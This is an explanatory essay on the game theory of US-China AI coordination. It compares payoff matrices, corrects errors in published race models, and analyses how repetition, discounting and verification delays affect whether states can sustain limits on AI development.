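# How repeated play, hidden information and linked issues change the game theory of international AI cooperation

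## The basic games and the problem of AI coordination

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strategists used it during the Cold War to think about nuclear deterrence and arms races, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to the competition between states to build advanced AI. Much of that work is about whether governments that distrust each other could agree to limit what they build, and would then keep the agreement.

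In an AI coordination regime, states set limits on AI development, monitor whether everyone observes them, and enforce them against violators. The limits could be mild, such as safety tests before release, or severe, such as a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain). A state cooperates when it keeps to the limits and defects when it exceeds them.

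### Two players with mixed motives

Most game-theoretic models have two players, the United States and China. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. American and Chinese models are also close in quality. According to HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), they have traded first place several times since early 2025, and the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends the two-player assumption by arguing that very few states have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

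*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who regard the US-China race as largely a Western story and think the real race is between companies, most of them American. If they are right, a model with two governments as its players has the wrong players, although governments would still have to sign and enforce any treaty.

Both governments have some reason to want limits. A state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers itself as well as its rival, so the danger is shared, unlike the danger from a rival's missiles. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that a race could provoke a preemptive attack, and that victory could concentrate power dangerously inside the winning country. Some official statements also suggest an interest in limits. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent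 said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

A state that holds back alone might never catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can substitute for people at most or all cognitive work.) His warning draws on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, quotes the warning but disputes his conclusion.

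Katzke and Futerman use rough numbers to show how fear of a rival could lead a government to build superintelligence. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally ruinous. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though building exposes all of humanity to the 10% risk. Trump gave a simpler reason in September 2026. He and Xi had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

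In the AI coordination problem, two states may both prefer shared limits to an open race, but each may still race because it fears being the only one to stop.

### How to read a payoff matrix

When two players each choose to cooperate or defect, four outcomes are possible. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and a payoff matrix lists both players' payoffs for each outcome. By convention, T (temptation) is a player's payoff from defecting alone, R (reward) its payoff from mutual cooperation, P (punishment) its payoff from mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) its payoff from cooperating alone. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

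| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **A defects** | T, S | P, P |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple example with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. So a state that builds alone gets T = 2 − 1 = 1, and its rival gets S = −2. If neither builds, each gets R = 0. If both build, neither can take anything, so each gets P = −1.

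If B abstains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by abstaining. Building is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is best whatever B does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this game is for both to build. That outcome is stable even though it leaves each player with −1, when each would get 0 if both abstained.

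Dominance is a stricter condition than equilibrium. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to guess what its rival will do, whereas many equilibria hold only because each side expects the other to play its equilibrium strategy.

### Five games

Comparing T with R shows whether a player does better by cooperating or defecting when the other cooperates, and comparing P with S shows the same for when the other defects. The matrices below use ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for its worst.

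The Prisoner's Dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it there in 1950. In the usual story the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other.

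| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Applied to AI, this means that each government would race regardless of what the other did, so a promise to stop would be worthless unless something changed the payoffs.

Deadlock differs in a single respect: the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The order is T > P > R > S.

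| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Governments that believe AI's dangers are small and its rewards large could be in this position, and they would then gain nothing from an agreement. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish this situation from a Prisoner's Dilemma, since both sides race in either case.

The Stag Hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each player ranks the outcomes R > T > P > S, where R is mutual cooperation, T is defecting while the other cooperates, P is mutual defection, and S is cooperating while the other defects.

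| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

For AI, this would mean that neither government wants to build a dangerous system if the other refrains, but each will build one if it expects the other to.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is worse for both than losing face, so the payoff order is T > R > S > P.

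| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, and in both one side gives way. The game would fit AI if two reckless programmes together would make catastrophe almost certain but one alone would be survivable. Each government would then try to convince the other that it will never slow down.

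In Harmony, the easy case, cooperating is the dominant strategy because R > T and S > P. One such ordering is R > T > S > P.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state in this game would limit its own AI even if its rival kept racing. That could make sense if a second uncontrolled system added to the danger from the first.

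Cooperation is the dominant strategy in Harmony but not in the Stag Hunt, though people often confuse the two games and say it is dominant in both. In a Stag Hunt, a player who expects defection does better to defect, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable outcomes. Katzke and Futerman describe the Stag Hunt correctly in their text, under the name "trust dilemma", but their matrix gives 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for defecting alone. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, these payoffs make cooperation dominant. Swapping the 2 and the 0 gives the game they describe.

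We can also use the corrected numbers to calculate how much trust a Stag Hunt requires. Let q be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating then yields 10q on average, and defecting yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever q is above only 1/9. But if the payoff from cooperating alone is −31 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80%. A finding that AI "is a Stag Hunt" is therefore only partly reassuring, because both versions are Stag Hunts with a cooperative equilibrium, yet two nervous governments could easily reach it in the first and miss it in the second.

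The subject of a dispute does not determine which game the parties are playing. "An AI arms race" can be any of several games, depending on how much each side values each outcome. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks by the games that could describe them. Of 1,612 entries, 604 involved real strategic interaction between several parties, and these fitted about three games each on average. The researchers had told the model to be generous, so the exact figure means little.

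### What the simplest models leave out

Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume in their basic model that the two countries play once and choose simultaneously. They also assume that both countries have the same information, and therefore the same view of what coming first is worth and how dangerous it is to rush. Roussel and colleagues also let states choose only once, and list this among their model's limitations.

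A state that cheats in a one-shot game faces no retaliation and no loss of reputation, because there are no later rounds. The payoffs from a single round can also be misleading about the stakes. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is a Deadlock, in which two players who both develop unsafely earn more in that round than two who both develop safely. Over the whole race, however, unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both would have done better to be safe, although unsafe development still earns more in every round.

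The assumption that everyone knows everything can fail in two separate ways. One is incomplete information, where a player does not know something fixed about the other, such as its capability or aims. Game theorists call this private characteristic the player's type. America's lead over China is an example, because each government knows its own secret programmes but has to guess at the other's. In September 2026 Trump put the lead at a year or more, while Stanford HAI's comparison six months earlier showed the top models almost level. The first is a lead in time and the second a gap in test scores, and a public ranking leaves out whatever a laboratory has not released.

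Under imperfect monitoring, a player sees only a delayed or noisy sign of the other's actions. Suppose the American and Chinese governments have both promised to cap the computing power used to train any one model. China can estimate how much electricity an American data centre draws, but the centre could be using it to train a forbidden model or to serve ordinary customers, and firm proof of a breach might arrive months late. Even if China knew America's capabilities and aims perfectly, it could still be unsure whether America was cheating in a given month.

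The remedies also differ. Inspections help with monitoring, and Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment works only if countries can detect defection. But an inspector who counts chips cannot tell whether a government plans to abandon the agreement next year. A rival needs to see a costly signal to judge that. Such a signal is an action that reveals a player's type because another type would lose too much by imitating it.

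### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from a set of payoffs and assumptions, but not which payoffs governments have, and much of the disagreement between modellers is about those payoffs. Laboratory experiments let researchers fix the payoffs and watch what people do, so they are good for testing, for example, whether falling behind makes people reckless. However, the participants are not heads of government and the stakes are small.

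Simulations can cover thousands of rounds or whole populations of players, but the players' behaviour depends heavily on the rules the programmer wrote. Language models can also take part. Cobben and colleagues asked them to recommend a choice in each scenario. Their recommendations are evidence about the advice officials might get from AI, but only weak evidence about what officials would do with it. Wargames put experienced people into a detailed crisis, but are usually run too few times to produce reliable statistics.

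Arms control shows how real governments behave when their survival is at stake, but there are few cases, and missiles are easier to count than AI training runs. The dealings between Washington and Beijing are the most direct evidence but also the hardest to interpret, because a president who says he will not slow down may be describing his preferences or bargaining.

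## Models of a single decision disagree about which game it is

Governments do not publish their payoffs, so modellers have to derive them from assumptions about what AI is worth, how dangerous it is and what an agreement would change. Ehrik Aldana did this in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a prize essay that The Yale Review of International Studies published in June 2018. The essay calculates each state's payoffs from that state's beliefs about benefits and harms, then uses the payoffs to determine the game instead of choosing one in advance. Checking the algebra shows that some of the essay's conclusions do not hold.

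### Building payoffs from beliefs

In Aldana's model, a state values an AI project as the probability of a good AI times its benefit, minus the probability of a bad AI times its harm. The state makes this calculation for AI developed inside the coordination regime and for its own project outside it. Inside the regime, it receives only a share of the benefit, but the harm is not divided, because a catastrophe would hit everyone.

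Suppose a state puts the benefit of a good AI at 13 and the harm of a bad one at 7. It thinks the regime has a 75% chance of producing a good AI and a 25% chance of producing a bad one. If it would receive half the benefit, the regime is worth 0.75 × 13 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 7 = 3.125 to it. If its own project has a 70% chance of producing a good AI and a 30% chance of producing a bad one, that project is worth 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 7 = 7. A rival project with the same odds adds an expected harm of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1.

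Three quantities are therefore enough to describe a state's position. R is the regime's value to the state, x is the value of the state's own project outside the regime, and H is the harm the state expects from the rival's project. Both R and x can be negative.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | R | R − H |
| **State defects** | R + x | x − H |

A state gains x by defecting if its rival cooperates, and x − R if its rival also defects, because the regime ends once both have left it.

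H appears in neither expression because, in this model, building does nothing to stop the rival. A state that expects terrible harm from its rival's project therefore has no more reason to build than one that expects none. The lack of any defensive effect is a large omission, because those who favour racing see racing partly as a defence.

The signs of x and x − R determine which game the states are in:

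| Condition | Game |
|---|---|
| x is below both 0 and R | Harmony |
| x is between 0 and R | Chicken |
| x is above both 0 and R, and R is above x − H | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| x is above both 0 and R, and R is below x − H | Deadlock |
| R is below x, and x is below 0 | Stag Hunt, if H is also greater than −R |

A Stag Hunt requires each state to expect the regime to do more harm than good, and to expect the same of its own project, though to a lesser degree. Two such states would rather have no AI at all. But if the regime is a complete moratorium, it produces neither benefit nor harm, so R is 0 and neither Stag Hunt nor Chicken is possible. The states are then in Harmony if x is negative, in a Prisoner's Dilemma if x is between 0 and H, and in Deadlock if x is above H.

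The Stag Hunt is so rare here because Aldana assumes that the regime survives a single defection, so both the defector and the state it cheated keep collecting their shares. That might be true of a joint laboratory that keeps publishing its results. But if a treaty lapsed at the first breach, a lone defector would get only x, and a lone cooperator would get −H. With x between 0 and R, the payoffs would then be ordered as in a Stag Hunt instead of Chicken. So two governments with the same beliefs about AI could be in either game, depending on what happens to the agreement after one of them breaks it.

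### Checking the examples

Aldana gives a numerical example of each of four games. The Chicken example is correct, and the Deadlock example has only a misprint in one payoff. The other two have more serious problems.

This is the example that Aldana labels a Stag Hunt:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.19, 2.71 | −4.91, 2.51 |
| **A defects** | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

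Each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. If A cooperates, B gets 2.71 by cooperating and 2.51 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting. The game is therefore Harmony, and neither state needs to trust the other. Aldana's text has the same confusion, since it describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt.

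In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, only A's payoffs fit the formula. A's payoffs are T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4 and S = 1.2, which imply x = 4.4 and H = 2. Mutual defection should then give A 4.4 − 2 = 2.4, which matches P. B's payoffs are T = 9, R = 3.2, P = 2.6 and S = 0.8, which imply x = 5.8 and H = 2.4. Mutual defection should then give B 5.8 − 2.4 = 3.4, not the listed 2.6. If B's other three payoffs are right, B prefers an open race (3.4) to the regime (3.2), so B is in Deadlock while A is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

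Giving both states A's payoffs produces a consistent and symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, which can serve as a running example for models with repetition, hidden information or linked issues:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3.2, 3.2 | 1.2, 7.6 |
| **A defects** | 7.6, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 |

The units are arbitrary, but the example shows how easily the game can change. If R stays at 3.2 and H at 2, the game depends only on x, the value of a state's own project. It is Harmony when x is below 0, Chicken from 0 to 3.2, a Prisoner's Dilemma from 3.2 to 5.2, and Deadlock above 5.2. A government that raised its estimate of x by about 20%, from 4.4 to 5.3, would go from wanting an agreement it could not trust to not wanting one. No government knows the value of superintelligence to within 20%, and Aldana concedes that states probably cannot put numbers on these quantities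 at all.

The essay recommends persuading elites and the public that AI could be catastrophic, in the hope of turning the situation into a Stag Hunt. In the algebra, greater fear of one's own project lowers x, and as x falls the running example changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken and then to Harmony. A campaign that only half succeeded could therefore leave each government hoping the other would hold back. Under the formula, any two states that value their own projects somewhat, and the regime more, are playing Chicken, whereas Aldana expects Chicken to be rare because it requires a sudden, one-off confrontation.

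Aldana also assumes that AI is most likely to cause harm when both states race, because both then neglect safety. This is plausible, but the worked examples use the same probability of harm whether one state races or both do. Applying the assumption to them would lower only P. In the running example, lowering P by more than 1.2 would put it below S and turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Much of the later disagreement is about how far the dangers of racing should lower P, and whether they should also lower T.

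### Arguments for a Stag Hunt

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers lower T so far that a state would not want to race even if its rival held back. They grant that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival, as those who favour racing assume. They try to show that a race is self-defeating under these assumptions.

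A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require the ability to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and none of them supports racing. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side could spare time for safety.

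They add that an AI could overpower every army and every competing AI only if its capabilities had grown extremely fast, which is also when its makers would find it hardest to control. Even if the makers did control it, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home. Because these dangers threaten a state that races alone, R is higher than T and the game is a Stag Hunt.

The argument is strong against someone who believes in the decisive advantage and ignores its consequences. It is weaker against someone who thinks the advantage would be smaller, because the case for preemptive war weakens along with it. It also leaves open how much the states must trust each other. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better bet when the probability that the rival cooperates is above

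(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the formula does not include that difference, R − P, as a separate term. Their corrected matrix requires only 11% confidence that the rival will hold back. In their other example, where an American superintelligence carries a 10% risk, the US government should build unless it is at least 90% sure that China will not. The 90% threshold follows more naturally from their assumptions, since a state that puts survival first and believes in decisive advantage will find it terrible to be left behind.

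Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a Stag Hunt more gradually. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma that represents the view of those who favour racing, and change one payoff at a time.

| Matrix | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | no level is enough |
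| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | no level is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | borderline | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 33% |

They ask readers to attach weight only to the order of the payoffs, so the 33% is an illustration and not an estimate.

P falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several largely independent catastrophes more likely. An AI could escape control, or its owner could use it to dominate others. A rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could cause a social collapse, or competition could push people to hand over power bit by bit. Technical work on keeping AI obedient would directly remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also leaves less time for that work, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

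T falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve domination. Domination might require a lead of many generations of AI, and a lead of one generation might give a state little. A lagging state could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI systems building better AI systems could suddenly accelerate progress and open up a large lead, but they argue that this acceleration would also make loss of control more likely.

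They conclude from the resulting matrix that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but racing is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Both give 3 against a cooperating rival, but against a racing rival, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. A state that sees any chance that its rival will race would therefore race too.

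The result therefore depends on raising R from 3 to 5. The increase represents the benefits of active cooperation, such as joint safety research and less risk of military escalation, and the paper's case for cooperation relies heavily on verification and enforcement. The top-left cell, which previously represented two states that merely refrained from racing, now represents two states with a working agreement. To that extent, using the matrix to judge whether an agreement would succeed means assuming that it does.

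A better argument for the same conclusion is that many of the dangers that lower P would also threaten a state that raced alone, though perhaps less severely. If those dangers also lowered T by one point, the third matrix would already be a Stag Hunt (T = 2, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and a state would need 50% confidence that its rival would cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's domination, which could put P below S. With their final values for T and R, the game would then be Harmony.

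In a Stag Hunt, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, pointing to low government investment and to researchers who still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung took a similar view of China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), writing that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States has more reason to hold back in a Stag Hunt, though still none in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

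Both works also warn that an American race could provoke a Chinese one. This seems plausible to me only as a claim about a sequence of moves, which a model cannot represent if both sides choose once and at the same time.

### How costly a catastrophe must be

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W = 1. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race model, theirs allows C to exceed the value of winning.

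If two equally capable states with W = 1 both pause, each wins half the time and so expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82% when σ, the model's measure of technological uncertainty, is 0.1. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 as long as C is below about 1.6. A state will therefore race while its rival pauses unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

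If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only when C is above about 8.9. The threshold is much higher in this case because pausing cuts a state's own chance of winning to 18% and leaves most of the danger in place. When C is between the two thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, a situation Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world.

Their formulas give these boundaries for two equally capable states:

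| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. So does greater uncertainty, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. The trust required also varies widely within the middle zone. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, a state needs to be 79% confident that its rival will pause, but raising C to 5 lowers that to 20%.

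The problem is different when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The leader is already likely to win and has little to gain from extra risk, whereas racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In this situation, American restraint would not be enough to produce a moratorium, even if the American lead were as large as Trump claims.

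The model makes a pause look attractive partly because delay carries no penalty. Two pausing states have the same chances of winning as two racing ones, and the winner gets the full value of superintelligence without the 15% risk. For equally capable states, mutual pausing is therefore always better than mutual racing, and Deadlock cannot occur. A government that wanted new medicines or economic growth soon would count the delay as a loss. The model also assumes that the race ends once one state succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a second dangerous system.

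Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. As evidence, they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These show growing concern, but none of them capped AI development, and a government can fund safety testing at any value of C. Neither Washington nor Beijing has unilaterally stopped developing AI, which counts against Harmony but doesn't distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt, because mutual racing is stable in both.

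### What Aldana left out

Aldana ends the essay by listing what the theory does not cover. States may play the game more than once and have different degrees of information, and economic policy, ideology and political institutions may complicate their diplomacy. Any of these could matter as much as the choice between the models above. In the running example, a state gains 4.4 by cheating on a cooperative rival, and the game ends before the rival can respond. The theory also assumes that both states know each other's preferences and behaviour perfectly, that they can bargain only over AI, and that each acts as a single person with one set of interests.

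## What repetition changes in theory

A government that breaks an AI agreement this year will deal with its rival again next year, and the rival can respond. In a repeated game, the same players play the same matrix, called the stage game, many times and can base each choice on what has happened so far.

### How patient a state must be

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. Receiving R in every period is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).

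The simplest way to deter cheating is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting for ever. Against a rival that plays it, a state that always cooperates gets R/(1 − δ). A state that defects gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2), the threshold is 4.4/5.2, or about 0.85. It is high because a state that cheats gains 4.4 at once and loses only 0.8 in each later period.

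Suppose the race also has a chance q of ending after each period, and that nothing afterwards depends on who cheated. A payoff in the next period is then worth only δ(1 − q) times the same payoff now. With δ = 0.95, cooperation holds only if q is below about 11%. If a period is a year, a constant 11% chance means an average wait of nine years, so a government that expected superintelligence to end the race sooner than that would cheat.

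These figures assume that the rival finds out and responds after one period. If that takes k periods, the cheat collects T in all of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A delay of four periods requires a δ of about 0.96. For a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the running example gives these limits:

| Time before the rival responds | Highest yearly chance of the race ending at which cooperation is stable |
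|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3% |

Detecting cheating quickly matters a great deal if governments think the race could end soon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related argument that verification lowers the expected value of cheating by making it harder to build a large lead.

A delay that is harmless when states sign an agreement can become dangerous later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries stop improving their best systems but their computing power keeps growing. With each month that passes, a secret project could make the same progress in less time. A follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Once this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens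 in month 18.9, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the mechanism should apply to any pause that lets countries keep accumulating chips.

### From a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt

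Repetition can also change which game the states are in. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each state chooses between two plans for the whole game, grim trigger and permanent defection. A permanent defector facing grim trigger gets 7.6 once and 2.4 ever after, an average of 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.92 per period. The other averages follow in the same way:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
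| **A plays grim trigger** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2.28, 2.92 |
| **A always defects** | 2.92, 2.28 | 2.4, 2.4 |

A Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt when it is repeated and the players care enough about future payoffs. Two modellers could therefore agree on every payoff in a single period and still disagree about which game describes international AI cooperation, because only one of them assumes that governments look ahead.

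At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice if the chance that the rival also plays it is above 30%. That chance must be above 90% at δ = 0.85, which is barely over the threshold, but only above 10% at δ = 0.95.

None of this helps states in Deadlock, because the threat of a permanent race doesn't deter them.

### Taking turns to defect

Oddly, repetition lets the two states in the running example do better by taking turns to exceed the limits than by both complying in every period. Each would get 7.6 and 1.2 in alternate periods, an average of 4.4, compared with 3.2 from mutual cooperation. Turn-taking is also easier to enforce than mutual cooperation. A state whose turn it is to comply would gain only 1.2 by defecting and would lose its own next turn to exceed the limits, so any δ above 0.23 is enough to deter it.

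Taking turns can leave both states better off than an open race, even in Deadlock. The figures used to introduce Aldana's formula (R = 3.125, x = 7 and H = 2.1) describe a Deadlock in which mutual defection gives each state 4.9, while alternating would give each about 5.6.

The reason is Aldana's generous assumption that the regime survives a single defection. Each state then averages R + (x − H)/2 over two turns. If the regime collapsed at the first breach, turn-taking in the running example would average only 1.2. A government seems very unlikely to let a rival race towards superintelligence this year in return for its own turn next year. Many definitions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma require 2R to exceed T + S, which rules out payoffs that make turn-taking at least as good as steady cooperation. The running example fails this condition.

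Changing this assumption also affects ordinary cooperation. If a breach ended the regime, a state would immediately gain only 1.2 by cheating. The patience threshold would fall from 0.85 to 0.6, making the treaty easier to enforce. But the victim of a breach would be worse off, so the treaty would be harder to trust. At δ = 0.9, the confidence each state needs would rise from 30% to 42%.

### Too many equilibria

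Turn-taking is one of a vast number of stable arrangements. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than an equilibrium of the stage game would. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold them to, though games with more than two players must also meet a technical condition. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

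In the running example, both results allow any feasible arrangement that gives each state more than 2.4. Mutual restraint qualifies because it gives each state 3.2. An arrangement in which one state exceeds the limits in four periods out of five and the other only in the fifth also qualifies, with averages of 6.32 and 2.48. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are.

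The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives little reason to expect it. The theorem is compatible with a treaty, an open race, or one side grossly exploiting the other, so observing any of these does little to confirm or refute it. Laboratory experiments are a better guide to which equilibrium people reach.

### When the race has an end

Cooperation unravels if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both will. Defection in the round before then costs nothing either, because the future is already lost, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. Abraham and colleagues note that mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known, finite number of rounds. (Agents built on language models also fought in every game with a fixed end in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games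 with LLMs* (2026).)

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little importance to this result because small changes overturn it, such as making the players unsure of the final date. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so this objection has some force for AI, but it weakens as the date seems to get closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two states that interact until AGI arrives and can comply, race openly or cheat in secret in each period. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, punishment deters them less and less because little time remains to punish.

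If both governments could foresee the month in which threats would stop working, that month would act as a known last round, and cooperation would break down in the earlier rounds too. RAND recommends preparing measures well before AGI arrives that make a state's position afterwards depend on how it behaved beforehand. For example, a state that cheated might forfeit a share of the benefits. However, a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not honour such an arrangement.

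Such a winner could end the game by making its rival unable to retaliate. Fearon makes the same point about civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may cripple its opponents in one move. Yet in Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, the threat of punishment can still work even though AGI ends the game.

In their model, each country develops AI at a baseline or an accelerated rate, and there is a fixed chance q per round that AGI arrives. The first country to reach it gets A and the other gets B. If either has accelerated, both also pay a catastrophe cost, c. When one country accelerates alone, the slower one has only a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. In the single game, restraint is stable if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. With repetition and grim trigger, and ignoring any profits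 made before AGI arrives, the condition becomes

c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If q is 10%, the catastrophe needs to be only a tenth as bad as in the single game to deter cheating. A country that cheats has a head start for just one round, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. After that, both countries accelerate, and the cheat faces the danger with no advantage. If the rival took four rounds to respond, the catastrophe would need to be 34% as bad as in the single game.

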